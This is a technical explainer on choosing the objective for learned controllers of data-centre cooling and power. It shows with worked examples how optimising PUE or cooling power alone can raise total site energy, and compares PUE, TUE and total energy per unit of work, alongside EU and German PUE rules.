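# Specifying full-system objectives for learned controllers of data-centre cooling and power

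## Where the electricity goes and what the controller can change

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers, the electrical equipment that powers them and the cooling equipment that removes their heat. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which was 17 per cent more than in 2024 and 1.5 per cent of world electricity demand. The IEA projected that they would use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 per cent of world demand.

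Most operators run their cooling on fixed rules. Some now use learned controllers, control programs whose behaviour is fitted to data or simulation instead of written out as rules by an engineer. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Li, 2019) lists Google's work on data-centre cooling among the early uses of reinforcement learning on a real physical system, and Meta has used the same method to adjust airflow since 2021. Engineers give such a controller a number to improve, often cooling power or a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE). That number can improve while the whole site uses more electricity, so anyone who specifies or judges the controller has to know where the electricity goes and which settings affect how much is used.

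### From the utility meter to the chip

Electricity usually enters a large site at several thousand volts, passes the utility's meter and goes through a transformer that lowers the voltage. It then reaches an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of power electronics and batteries that carries the load for the seconds or minutes until backup generators start. Many UPS designs convert the incoming alternating current to direct current and back again, which loses a few per cent of the power as heat. Power distribution units then split the supply among the rows of server racks.

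Inside the server, a power supply converts alternating current to low-voltage direct current. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024), a manual for the US Department of Energy, puts the efficiency of older rack-server supplies at 60 to 70 per cent and that of the best current ones at up to 92 per cent. To deliver 100 watts to the components, a supply that is 65 per cent efficient draws 154 watts, while one that is 92 per cent efficient draws 109. Efficiency usually peaks when the supply runs at 40 to 60 per cent of its capacity, so a controller that limits server power also changes the conversion loss.

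Voltage regulators on the circuit board lower the voltage again, to roughly the one volt a modern processor needs. The rest of the server's power goes to memory, storage, network parts and the small fans that pull air through the case.

### From the chip to the outside air

Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In an air-cooled room, the racks stand in rows with alternating cold and hot aisles between them. Server fans draw cool air from the cold aisle and blow it out into the hot aisle. According to Van Geet and Sickinger, the air warms by about 6 °C to more than 22 °C as it passes through the server, depending on the machine and its load. A room air unit collects the hot air, cools it and returns it to the cold aisle.

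Smaller sites often use room units with their own refrigerant compressors. At many larger sites, the unit blows air across a coil of chilled water, which carries the heat to a chiller. The chiller is a refrigeration machine whose compressor moves the heat into a second water loop. That loop runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat into the atmosphere. When the weather is cool enough, an economiser uses outside air or tower water for cooling, with the compressor off or at low load. Operators want to raise the supply-air temperature mainly because warmer supply air permits warmer chilled water, which makes the chiller more efficient and increases the number of hours in which the economiser can take over.

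Some sites have no chiller. Most of Meta's existing data centres draw in outdoor air through louvres on an upper floor, mix it with warm server exhaust if it is too cold, filter it, mist it with water when it is too hot or too dry, and push it down to the servers with a wall of fans. In that design, the remaining savings are mainly in fan electricity and water.

AI hardware is changing how data centres remove heat from racks. *Energy and Thermal Efficiency*, a 2026 guidance chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives 40 to 100 kilowatts per rack for clusters of graphics processors, against 5 to 10 for older racks. Air cannot easily carry that much heat away, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. A coolant distribution unit moves the heat from the chip loop into the building's water loop. Because the liquid can run quite warm, many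 sites can cool it with dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators with fans, and leave the chiller off. Room air still has to cool the parts without plates.

### The settings and how fast they act

A supervisory controller usually changes setpoints, the target values for lower-level equipment controls, and rarely drives a compressor or valve itself. If it raises the supply-air setpoint from 22 °C to 23 °C, the room unit's control loop partly closes the chilled-water valve until the air leaving the unit reaches 23 °C.

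| Stage | What a controller can set | Typical time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Power cap, clock-speed limit | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Batteries | Charge or discharge rate | Under a second, for as long as the stored energy lasts |
| Room air units | Supply-air temperature, fan speed | Fans within a minute; temperatures at the racks over several minutes |
| Coolant distribution units | Coolant temperature, pump speed | Flow within seconds; temperature in a minute or more |
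| Chillers | Chilled-water temperature, number of machines running | Several minutes to half an hour |
| Towers, dry coolers, economisers | Fan speed, water temperature, switch to outside cooling | Minutes to tens of minutes |

These times are rough orders of magnitude. They vary with the volume of water and air in the plant, so a specifier should measure them on site by changing one setting and recording the response. The table omits transformers and distribution units because a controller can adjust almost nothing in them. Their losses rise and fall with the load.

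The computing load can change much faster than the cooling. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of rated server capacity within a second in AI data centres, which is too fast for any chiller to follow. Batteries and other storage have to smooth the electrical load, while the cooling system relies on the heat capacity of its air, water and metal and on whatever margin the operator has left in the setpoints.

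Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so a fan that slows by a fifth needs only about half the power (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Server fans follow the same law, but a site controller does not usually command them. The server's firmware speeds them up when the server gets hotter inside, and the site controller affects them only through the temperature of the air it supplies. Van Geet and Sickinger describe a server whose fans turn 30 per cent faster when the incoming air warms from 25 °C to 33 °C, which more than doubles their power. They judge, however, that in most cases the warmer air saves much more power in cooling than the fans add.

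### Power usage effectiveness

The common metric for all this equipment is PUE, which is total site energy divided by the energy that the IT equipment uses. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, began promoting it in 2007, and it became an international standard in 2016. IT power is what the servers, storage and network gear draw, including the losses in the servers' power supplies and the power used by their internal fans. ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* therefore counts the extra power these fans draw in warm air as IT equipment power. Overhead power is everything else, such as chillers, pumps, room fans, lighting and the losses in the UPS and the distribution system.

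Take a site with 1,000 kW of IT power and 300 kW of overhead. Its total is 1,300 kW, and its PUE over any period in which those figures hold is

PUE = (1,000 + 300) / 1,000 = 1.3.

If the operator cuts the overhead to 250 kW and the IT power stays the same, the PUE falls to 1.25. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Official figures use energy over a long period, typically a year, because the ratio varies with the weather and the load. Operators also compute it live. ASHRAE recommends PUE "as a control target", meaning that operators track the ratio in near-real time to see the effect of changing a setpoint. It lists measures of water, carbon and IT utilisation alongside PUE.

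### How warm the air may be

The temperature of the air entering a server, called the inlet temperature, limits what a cooling controller can change. The fifth edition of ASHRAE's *Thermal Guidelines for Data Processing Environments* (2021) recommends 18 to 27 °C for equipment classes A1 to A4. DCD's *The common misconceptions of using the ASHRAE Thermal Guidelines*, a trade-press article with contributions from two ASHRAE subcommittee chairs, treats that edition as current. ASHRAE (2025) still gave 27 °C as its recommended temperature in a letter to the European Commission. ASHRAE's *Data Center Resource Page* explains that since 2024 the society has been moving its printed series into an online encyclopedia that will eventually replace the books. A specification should therefore name the edition or dated encyclopedia entry it relies on. Densely packed air-cooled servers have a separate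 class, H1, and the encyclopedia adds new classes for liquid cooling.

The recommended range sits within wider "allowable" ranges, which run from 15–32 °C for class A1 to 5–45 °C for class A4. Manufacturers test that their equipment works within these limits, but those tests don't establish long-term reliability. DCD notes that a server in the allowable range may also trigger its own power and thermal management, which can slow computing. ASHRAE's letter cites reports of operators exceeding 27 °C, with 29.4 °C at Facebook and 35 °C at a Microsoft site in Dublin. ASHRAE advises against a general move to higher temperatures and asks for a detailed engineering study of each site first.

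The inlet temperature at some servers is several degrees higher than the supply-air temperature from the room unit, because hot exhaust leaks around and over the racks. Van Geet and Sickinger advise operators to control cooling using temperatures measured at the equipment inlets, to raise temperatures in small steps, and to aim for 25 or 26 °C so that an error does not push the warmest inlet past the limit.

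### Three ways to choose a setpoint

Suppose a controller sets the supply-air temperature every five minutes. An engineer could give it fixed rules, such as lowering the setpoint by half a degree if the warmest inlet exceeds 26 °C and raising it by half a degree if every inlet is below 24 °C. Anyone can read such rules and predict what they will do, but they ignore most of what the sensors record. Meta's earlier rule for airflow used only a few inputs, including the IT load, the cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference between the aisles. It usually took a simple linear form, although conditions at different points in the room affect one another in complicated ways.

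Reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with one that training produces. It has four basic parts:

- The *state* is the set of readings at a given moment, here the outdoor temperature and humidity, the IT power, the present supply-air temperature and the inlet temperatures.
- The *action* is the controller's choice, for example a new setpoint of 23 °C.
- The *reward* is a number that scores what happened next. It might be the cooling power with a minus sign, so that 190 kW scores better than 200 kW, with a large deduction if any inlet passes 27 °C.
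- The *policy* is the mapping from states to actions. It is often a neural network, and training adjusts it until its actions earn more reward.

A reward rates the action taken but doesn't identify the right one, so the training program has to try alternatives and compare. It also has to account for delayed effects. A warmer setpoint cuts the chiller's work fairly soon, but the racks may take ten minutes to heat up, so a score that stopped at the next reading would not include the harm. Training therefore maximises a sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward about eight hours away still counts for a little over a third of its value.

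Trial and error on a live plant could overheat real servers. Engineers can avoid this with offline training, in which the program learns from stored data instead of experimenting on the equipment. Many also use a simulator, a computer model of the building that calculates the effects of each action. Meta combines the two. Its program starts from a recorded state, tries many airflow setpoints in the simulator, keeps the pairs of state and action that earned the best reward, and fits the policy to those pairs. The simulator solves physical equations for the building, using the schedule of setpoints along with the weather and IT load, which the engineers supply. In one pilot region, the resulting policy cut the supply fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Meta gives no figure for the change in the site's total electricity use.

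Model-predictive control plans with an explicit model of the plant while the plant runs. Every five minutes it takes the latest readings, uses the model to predict cooling power and inlet temperatures over, say, the next two hours, and searches for the sequence of setpoints with the lowest total cost that keeps every predicted inlet at or below 27 °C. It applies only the first setpoint, then measures and plans again five minutes later, which corrects for some of the model's errors. A trained policy has done most of its computation beforehand and needs only a quick calculation to turn readings into a setpoint. Model-predictive control does more computation at each step, but engineers can write the temperature limit directly into the search and inspect the plan before it takes effect. The two approaches overlap. Li points out that some reinforcement learning also uses a model, which may come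 from data, and a predictive controller with a model fitted to plant data is also a learned controller.

Both methods depend on a reward or cost formula that a person wrote. Li illustrates the risk with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to become gold but did not mean to include his food. If the formula used to choose the supply-air setpoint leaves out a load, or the model holds that load constant, the controller will not account for how the setpoint affects that load, however well it optimises.

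## When a better efficiency score hides a higher total

Let I be the energy the IT equipment uses over some period, and F the overhead energy over the same period. The site's total energy is I + F, and its PUE is (I + F)/I, or 1 + F/I. A new setpoint may change I by dI and F by dF, where a negative value means a fall. Suppose the servers complete the same computing before and after the change.

The total falls only if dI + dF is negative, so when IT energy rises, the overhead has to drop by more than that rise. PUE improves on a weaker condition. The new ratio of overhead to IT energy, (F + dF)/(I + dI), is lower than the old one whenever

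dF < (F/I) dI.

If the setpoint doesn't change IT energy, dI is zero and both conditions reduce to dF < 0, so a lower PUE means lower total energy. If IT energy rises, PUE can improve even when the overhead also rises, as long as dF is less than (F/I) dI. For any dF between −dI and (F/I) dI, PUE improves while the site uses more energy.

The table applies this to a site with 1,000 kW of IT power and 300 kW of overhead.

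| Outcome | IT power (kW) | Overhead (kW) | Total (kW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 1.300 |
| Overhead falls by more than IT power rises | 1,020 | 270 | 1,290 | 1.265 |
| Overhead falls by less than IT power rises | 1,020 | 290 | 1,310 | 1.284 |
| Both rise | 1,020 | 305 | 1,325 | 1.299 |
| IT power falls by more than overhead rises | 980 | 310 | 1,290 | 1.316 |

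The last outcome saves as much as the first change in the table, yet its PUE is the worst in the table, worse than leaving the plant alone. A controller that minimises overhead power would also wrongly favour the third row, where overhead falls by 10 kW but the total rises by 10 kW. It would avoid the fourth row, but PUE is more dangerous in this respect because extra IT power improves it directly.

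*Energy-Aware Workflow Execution* (2025), an overview of energy-saving techniques for scientific computing clusters, notes that running IT equipment inefficiently improves PUE. It reports that servers can draw up to half of their peak power even when they are doing no work. For example, if a data centre draws 1,300 kW at a PUE of 1.300, switching off idle machines that draw 50 kW might also reduce cooling power by 10 kW. The total would fall to 1,240 kW, but PUE would worsen to 1.305.

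Moving a load between IT and overhead has a similar effect. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) counts server fans as IT energy and pumps as cooling energy, as is usual. If liquid cooling replaced 40 kW of server fans with 15 kW of pumps, the site would save 25 kW, but its PUE would rise from 1.300 to 1.328.

### Why a low PUE makes masking easier

At a site with a PUE of P, the overhead is P − 1 times the IT energy, so an x per cent rise in IT energy cancels an x/(P − 1) per cent cut in overhead.

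| PUE before the change | Cut in overhead that a 1% rise in IT energy cancels |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 2% |
| 1.3 | 3.3% |
| 1.1 | 10% |
| 1.04 | 25% |

A site with 1,000 kW of IT power and a PUE of 1.1 has 100 kW of overhead and draws 1,100 kW in total. If a controller cuts the overhead to 90 kW while server power rises to 1,010 kW, the operator can report a 10 per cent cut in overhead and a PUE of 1.089, but the site still draws 1,100 kW. A 1 per cent change in server power is easy to miss because the computing load can move it by far more than that from one hour to the next.

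Many large sites already work in this range. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026), a critique of the industry's efficiency claims, puts big data centres at a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, calculate that the best current liquid-cooled designs could reach 1.07 to 1.08 and emerging ones 1.03 to 1.04. *Plateau That Never Comes* also notes that total electricity use has kept growing as PUE improved, mostly because operators have installed more computing. The fault derived here is separate from that growth and appears even when the amount of computing stays the same.

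### Why warmer air raises server power

The heat that air removes from a server is proportional to its flow rate and to how many degrees it warms on the way through. Warmer incoming air is closer to the chips' temperature limit, so the fans have to move more of it to remove the same heat.

Airflow through a given server rises in proportion to fan speed, and the pressure needed to push it through rises with the square of the speed. Fan power is airflow multiplied by pressure, so it rises with the cube of the speed. Real equipment departs from this cube law. For cooling-tower fans, Zhang and colleagues use an exponent of 1.5, based on operating data, instead of the ideal 3. A specifier can start with the cube law for server fans but should check it against measured server power.

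Warmer chips also draw more power themselves. A transistor that is switched off still lets a small current through, called leakage, and this current grows as the chip heats up. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) describes this growth as exponential. It attributes about 30 to 50 per cent of a modern system's power under normal conditions to static consumption, which is the power drawn whether or not the circuits are switching. Over a working server's limited temperature range, the increase can look almost linear.

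Inside the server, faster fans keep the chips cooler and reduce leakage, as *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) explains, but they use more power. Zapater, Tuncer and colleagues built a controller that searches for the fan speed with the lowest sum of fan and leakage power as the server runs. Some machines may have little left to gain from this. *Experimental Analysis of Server Fan Control Strategies* applied wind-tunnel results by calculation to a data centre cooled by fresh air, and found that the manufacturer's own fan control already reached the minimum. It also found that lowering PUE can raise the power of the whole data centre.

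A site controller cannot change this behaviour. Suppose server fans use 40 kW of the 1,000 kW of IT power when the air enters at 25 °C, and cooling uses 200 kW of the 300 kW of overhead. The controller lets the inlet temperature rise to 33 °C, and the fans turn 30 per cent faster, the same increase as in Van Geet and Sickinger's example. Fan power rises by a factor of 1.3³, or about 2.2, to 88 kW, an increase of 48 kW.

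The cooling savings depend on the plant. *ETCInfer* (2026), a scheduling method that plans AI work and cooling together, assumes that each extra degree Celsius cuts cooling power by 2 to 3 per cent where a chiller supplies the room units, and by 3 to 4 per cent where the room units have their own compressors. Over eight degrees, the chilled-water plant saves 32 to 48 kW and the compressor units save 48 to 64 kW. A site needs to save 48 kW to break even, so total power rises or stays level with the chilled-water plant and falls or stays level with the compressor units. PUE improves in every case, from 1.30 to between 1.23 and 1.26.

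If the fans had started at 20 kW, they would have added only 24 kW, and the warmer setting would have saved energy with either plant. The result therefore depends on the fans' share of server power, which a site meter can't show if it records only the racks' total draw.

### What measurements show for older and newer servers

Most of the published measurements for air-cooled servers are more than ten years old. *Data Center Operating Temperature* (Moss, 2011), a Dell white paper, reports that fan speeds usually reach their minimum at an inlet temperature of around 24 °C. In the servers Dell tested for the paper's 2009 version, a bank of fans used about 10 watts at that temperature and at least five times as much at the highest allowable temperature. In the servers Dell was selling by 2011, the fans used about 8 watts at 24 °C and about twice that at 35 °C. The extra fan power needed with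 hot air had therefore fallen from 40 watts or more per server to about 8.

The Green Grid, the consortium that promoted PUE, published a wider comparison soon afterwards. According to AIwire (2012), servers drew up to 20 per cent more power at the top of their permitted range (35 or 40 °C, depending on the class) than at 20 °C. Fan power grew faster than leakage power. The increase was smaller in newer servers, varied by make, and was largest in the thinnest rack servers, whose small fans have to spin fast. PUE fell even though the servers used more power. ASHRAE's 2011 curves are also based on fan power and leakage, and they show that the airflow a server needs rises nonlinearly with temperature.

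For recent AI hardware, the best figure for how power rises with coolant temperature comes from Zhang and colleagues. They use measurements from a server full of graphics processors, with liquid-cooled plates on the chips, running a machine-learning training job at coolant temperatures of 24, 39 and 47 °C. The server's power rose by about 0.28 per cent per degree, which the study attributes to leakage current in the chips. At that rate, a 10 °C rise would add 28 kW to a 1,000 kW hall. The rate comes from one server, one kind of job and three temperatures, so it may not hold for another generation of chips.

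### The ENERGY STAR example

The best-known example of this problem comes from ENERGY STAR, the US government's energy-efficiency programme. An operator of a densely packed data centre raises the inlet temperature from 79 °F to 84 °F (about 26 °C to 29 °C), above ASHRAE's recommended limit. Cooling energy falls by 10 per cent, but IT energy rises by 20 per cent. PUE improves, even though total energy use rises by 8 per cent, or 80,000 kWh.

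The page omits the starting amounts, but they can be calculated from the percentages if IT and cooling make up the whole total. The increase of 80,000 kWh is 8 per cent of the starting total, so that total is 1,000,000 kWh. If I is the starting IT energy and F the starting cooling energy, both in kWh, then I + F = 1,000,000 and 0.2I − 0.1F = 80,000, which gives I = 600,000 and F = 400,000.

| | Before (kWh) | After (kWh) |
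|---|---|---|
| IT energy | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Cooling energy | 400,000 | 360,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,080,000 |
| PUE | 1.67 | 1.50 |

This is a reconstruction of an illustrative case, and ENERGY STAR does not present its numbers as measurements from a particular site. The arithmetic is consistent, but the increase in IT energy is hard to reconcile with the measured curves. The Green Grid gave 20 per cent as an upper figure for a rise of 15 or 20 °C, whereas here the same increase comes from a rise of less than 3 °C. If fans used 5 per cent of IT energy at the start, they would have to use five times as much at 29 °C to account for the increase. Dell's older servers reached that level only at the top of their temperature range.

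Whether total energy rises or falls depends on this number. Cooling saves 40,000 kWh, so the site breaks even if IT energy rises by 6.7 per cent. At the average rate implied by the Green Grid's worst case, about 1.3 per cent per degree Celsius, IT energy would rise by less than 4 per cent and the total would fall. IT energy rises faster at the warm end of the range, so this outcome is less certain. The example is good evidence that PUE can mislead, but it only weakly supports the claim that a site will use more energy overall at 29 °C.

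### The temperature with the lowest total

Dell went on to look for the inlet temperature at which servers and cooling together use the least power. Moss describes two stages. Dell first measured the power and airflow of several types of server in thermal chambers across a wide range of inlet temperatures. APC, a maker of power and cooling equipment, then walled off part of a test facility, filled it with racks of simulators that produced the same heat and airflow as the servers, and adjusted the chilled water and supply air to match Dell's temperatures.

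Cooling energy fell as the air got warmer, but IT power started to climb in the mid-20s Celsius. Their sum was lowest between 24 and 27 °C. The room fans also had to speed up to meet the servers' demand for air, and including their power narrowed the best range to 24 to 26 °C. When Moss substituted figures for newer servers, the minimum appeared to move to just above 27 °C. This result was calculated using data from the earlier test, but the shift makes sense because the newer servers' fans needed much less power.

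Hewlett-Packard reported a test in 2011 that tracked the cost of completing the same task, so the servers did equal work. *Airflow Management Considerations for a New Data Center*, a page from Upsite, which sells airflow products, reproduces the results. The last column below is calculated from them by dividing the cost by PUE, which gives relative IT energy on the assumption that the cost was all electricity at one price.

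| Inlet temperature | PUE | Cost of the task | Implied IT energy (20 °C = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1.27 | $510 | 100 |
| 25 °C | 1.20 | $501 | 104 |
| 30 °C | 1.19 | $565 | 118 |
| 35 °C | 1.18 | $601 | 127 |

From 20 to 25 °C, both PUE and cost fell. From 25 to 35 °C, PUE fell by another 0.02, but cost rose by 20 per cent. A controller trained on PUE would have set the temperature to 35 °C, the most expensive of the four settings. The data are second-hand and Upsite's summary says little about the servers, but the increase in IT energy is of the same order as the Green Grid's upper figure.

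The minimum also depends on the servers' workload. Electronics Cooling's *A Simple Method to Understand Trade-Offs in Data Center Cooling* (2015) combined ASHRAE's server curves with a simple model of the plant. High-performance or heavily used servers gave a clear minimum. Lightly used servers, which need less air, reached theirs at warmer temperatures, but raising the temperature above 24 °C saved little compared with raising it from 15 to 24 °C. The article suggests that a designer might give up that small saving and run cooler, to leave more time if the cooling fails.

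Climate matters as well, because it determines how much cooling energy is left to save. Zhang and colleagues modelled liquid-cooled racks in 57 cities, with coolant entering the rack at 20 to 50 °C. For systems that reject heat by evaporating water, the total was lowest at 31 °C in Hong Kong and at 21 °C in San Francisco. In both cities, the cooling part of PUE kept improving above those temperatures.

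The study's other figures help explain the gap. Warming the coolant from 20 to 35 °C saves between 13 and 60 per cent of cooling energy, depending on the climate, and adds about 4.2 per cent to server power (0.28 per cent per degree). Where the saving is 60 per cent, it offsets the extra server power if cooling originally used at least 7 per cent as much energy as the IT equipment. Where the saving is 13 per cent, cooling would have had to start at 32 per cent, far above the level in any of the modelled systems. In a cool climate the chillers are already off for most of the year, so warmer coolant can save little more.

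Zhang and colleagues expect better cold plates to weaken this trade-off in future chips. If server power stopped rising with coolant temperature, the setting with the lowest cooling energy would also have the lowest total.

### When cooler air lowers the total

A controller trained on a narrow score can also reject a setting that saves energy. Suppose the site with the chilled-water plant in the earlier fan example already supplies its servers at 33 °C, and its cooling power changes at the lower rate of 2 per cent per degree. The site draws 1,048 kW for IT and 268 kW for overhead, or 1,316 kW in all, and its PUE is 1.256. If a learned controller brings the inlet temperature back to 25 °C, the server fans use 48 kW less and the cooling plant uses 32 kW more. The total falls to 1,300 kW, but PUE rises to 1.300.

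Training on PUE would teach the controller to avoid the cooler setting, even though the site uses 16 kW less at that setting. Training on cooling power alone would have the same effect, because it leaves out the server fans, which are the only source of the saving.

### When warmer air lowers the total

A cold data centre is still inefficient. In the Hewlett-Packard test, the site at 20 °C cost more to run than the site at 25 °C, and Moss found large savings in cooling between 13 °C and the mid-20s, a range in which server fans hardly respond. ENERGY STAR's guidance on raising temperatures, written with thermostats as low as 55 °F (13 °C) in mind, says that any data centre will save energy by doing so. This fits the measurements for rooms that start out cold, but the agency's own example with 84 °F air shows that it can't hold at every temperature.

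The size of the saving is often overstated. ENERGY STAR gives up to 4 per cent of *cooling* costs per degree. Data Center Dynamics' *Warm data centers* reports a claim by the US General Services Administration of 4 per cent of *total* energy per degree. At a site that draws 1,300 kW, of which 200 kW goes to cooling, the first rate would save up to 8 kW per degree and the second 52 kW, so four degrees at the second rate would save 208 kW, more than the entire cooling plant uses.

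Economisers change the balance because turning the compressor off eliminates most of the cooling energy. The operator then chooses between tolerating warmer outside air and starting the chiller. Moss found no temperature within the servers' limits at which the chiller would be the better option, and estimated that the crossover was above 38 °C. That estimate is an extrapolation from the APC test, but field experience is consistent with it. According to Data Center Dynamics, in 2008 Intel ran 450 servers for ten months without external cooling, in air that reached 33.3 °C, beside another 450 in a conventional room. The company reported no ill effects and claimed to have saved 67 per cent of its power budget.

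Some claims for warm operation leave out the server side. Equinix, which rents space to other companies for their servers, said it would raise its halls from 20–22 °C to 27 °C and improve efficiency by up to 10 per cent in various locations, according to Techgoondu's *Equinix to raise data centre temperature ranges to boost energy efficiency* (2022). The change stays within the recommended range and probably saves energy. But where tenants pay for the power their racks draw, they pay for any extra server fan power, which also improves the landlord's PUE.

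A 2023 analysis described in ScienceBlog's *Heating data centers to 105 degrees could save big* makes a more radical proposal to run halls at 41 °C, which would save up to 56 per cent of cooling costs. Its senior author, Shengwei Wang, proposed redesigning servers to run that hot. Without such servers, the cooling saving is a poor guide to the total, and Wang's later work with Zhang and Masanet includes the increase in server power.

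### Checking a proposed score

Putting a plainly bad change into a score's formula shows whether the score has this fault. If the server fans draw one more kilowatt while the computing and everything else stay the same, the score should get worse. Total power does get worse, rising by exactly one kilowatt, but cooling power doesn't change, and PUE at the 1,000 kW site improves slightly, from 1.3000 to 1.2997. TUE, which divides the total by the energy that reaches the computing components, also gets worse, so some engineers propose it as a fix.

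The second check pairs the extra kilowatt with a half-kilowatt cut in cooling power. The site then draws half a kilowatt more than before, so a sound score should still get worse, but cooling power and PUE both improve. A score that passes both checks removes one source of error but doesn't guarantee a good policy; one simulated agent, for example, always chose the coldest setting.

PUE can mislead a controller only if the controller's actions can change IT power. An engineer can test this by raising the supply air temperature by one degree, holding the computing load steady, waiting for the racks to settle and reading the IT and cooling meters together. If IT power stays flat, PUE and total power will rank the two settings in the same order. If IT power rises, the engineer should compare the increase with the drop in cooling power, both in kilowatts. The engineer should repeat the test near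 the warmest setting the controller may choose, because server fans that barely speed up in response at 22 °C may speed up sharply at 27 °C.

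## Choosing which energy flows to count and how to meter them

An operator can settle the question for one site on one day by raising the setpoint by a degree and reading both meters. A controller chooses a setpoint every few minutes, so whoever specifies it has to decide beforehand which energy flows count toward its score. This decision sets the boundary, and the table compares four places to draw it.

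| Boundary | What it counts | What it leaves out | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant only | Chillers, towers, pumps, room fans | Server fans, chip leakage, electrical losses | Anyone who runs the plant |
| PUE | All site energy, relative to IT energy | Waste inside the IT equipment; the computing completed | An operator or landlord with a site meter and a meter on the IT supply |
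| TUE | All site energy, relative to the energy that reaches the computing components | Extra power drawn by the components themselves; the computing completed | The owner of the servers, usually with some estimation |
| Total site energy per unit of useful work | All site energy and the computing completed | Water, reused heat and carbon | An operator that runs both the building and the computing |

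Total site energy for a given amount of work is the best default score for a cooling controller, because it is the only one in the table that gets worse whenever the site draws an extra kilowatt for the same computing. A landlord who cannot count tenants' work can still use total site power in kilowatts and correct for changes in the tenants' load.

### The case for PUE

ISO/IEC (2026) published the second edition of the international standard for PUE in January, replacing the 2016 edition. The new edition updates the measurements required at the data-centre boundary and adds a variant for data centres that share a building with other uses. It has three measurement categories, from basic to advanced, and sets no limits or targets.

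PUE also appears in law. In the EU, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power already report to a European database each year. On 21 September 2026 the European Commission announced a scheme to turn some of those figures into public labels, starting in August 2027. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), a PUE of 1.15 or less would earn an A and anything above 1.9 a G. The European Parliament and the Council have two months to object. The Commission is also consulting until 14 December on binding minimum standards, for which PUE is a candidate measure. The labels would not show a site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), so a site could improve its grade while using more electricity.

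Germany already has binding PUE limits. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Data centre update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, data centres opened before July 2026 must reach an annual average PUE of 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030. Newer ones must reach 1.2 within two years of opening. A government bill would relax the limits for older sites to 1.6 and 1.4 and give new sites four years to comply. The bill had its first reading on 24 September, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026). Netzpolitik's *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (2026) says the final vote is expected in November. It also reports that about a third of the sites listed individually in a new German register have a PUE above 1.5, so many operators will have to lower their PUE under either version.

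The strongest practical argument for PUE comes from colocation, where a landlord runs the building and tenants own the servers. The landlord can meter the power that goes to each rack but usually can't see how much of it the fans use or what the servers are computing. According to an article in Data Center Dynamics, this is one reason few operators have adopted TUE. The article quotes the chief technology officer of Kao Data, a British colocation company, as arguing that PUE remains the best option until operators have more detailed data.

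Tenants still affect a landlord's PUE. If they leave half the racks empty, the fixed part of the overhead is spread over less IT energy and the ratio rises. The law firm Gleiss Lutz criticises the German rule for this reason, because landlords can influence their tenants' equipment only through contracts. Current German law at least requires operators to tell customers their annual energy use. An earlier ministry draft of the bill would have removed that duty, against the advice of the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute.

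A legal limit on PUE can conflict with saving energy. Suppose a new German site draws 1,000 kW for IT and 200 kW for overhead, which puts its PUE exactly at the limit of 1.2. Its operator switches off idle servers that draw 50 kW, and cooling power falls by 8 kW. The site now uses 58 kW less, but its PUE rises to 1,142/950, or 1.202, just above the limit. The operator should still minimise total energy, but treat the annual PUE as a constraint, with enough margin that IT savings don't push it over the limit.

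### Counting the losses inside the server

Patterson, Poole and colleagues (2013), in *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*, set out to fix the part of PUE that depends on where the equipment sits. The team came from Intel and three US national laboratories and belonged to a working group on efficient supercomputing. They defined two ratios:

ITUE = IT energy / energy reaching the computing components

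TUE = PUE × ITUE = total site energy / energy reaching the computing components

The computing components include processors, memory, storage and network parts. Fans, power supplies and voltage regulators count as overhead even when inside the server. James Hamilton, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, had already proposed nearly the same ratio in a blog post, *PUE and Total Power Usage Efficiency (tPUE)*. He noted that some suppliers of containerised data centres counted the whole container as IT equipment, including its air handlers and transformers, which made their PUE look very low.

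Patterson and colleagues illustrate the problem with three data centres that do identical work. One has fans in both the building and the servers, another only in the servers, and the third only in the building. Patterson and colleagues give no power figures, so the table uses invented ones. In all three data centres, the components receive 900 kW, power conversion in the servers loses 60 kW, and overhead other than room fans uses 250 kW.

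| Location of the fans | Server fans (kW) | Room fans (kW) | Total (kW) | PUE | TUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and servers | 40 | 50 | 1,300 | 1.300 | 1.444 |
| Servers only | 110 | 0 | 1,320 | 1.234 | 1.467 |
| Building only | 0 | 60 | 1,270 | 1.323 | 1.411 |

The site with fans only in its servers has the best PUE but uses the most energy. TUE ranks the three sites correctly because its denominator, the energy reaching the components, is the same at each.

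The paper's numerical example compares two servers whose components draw the same power but whose supporting parts differ in quality.

| | Standard parts | Efficient parts |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, memory and other components (W) | 198 | 198 |
| Power supply losses (W) | 58 | 18 |
| Voltage regulator losses (W) | 56 | 38 |
| Fans (W) | 18 | 12 |
| Whole server (W) | 330 | 266 |
| ITUE | 1.67 | 1.34 |
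| PUE of a site with 10,000 servers | 1.60 | 1.74 |
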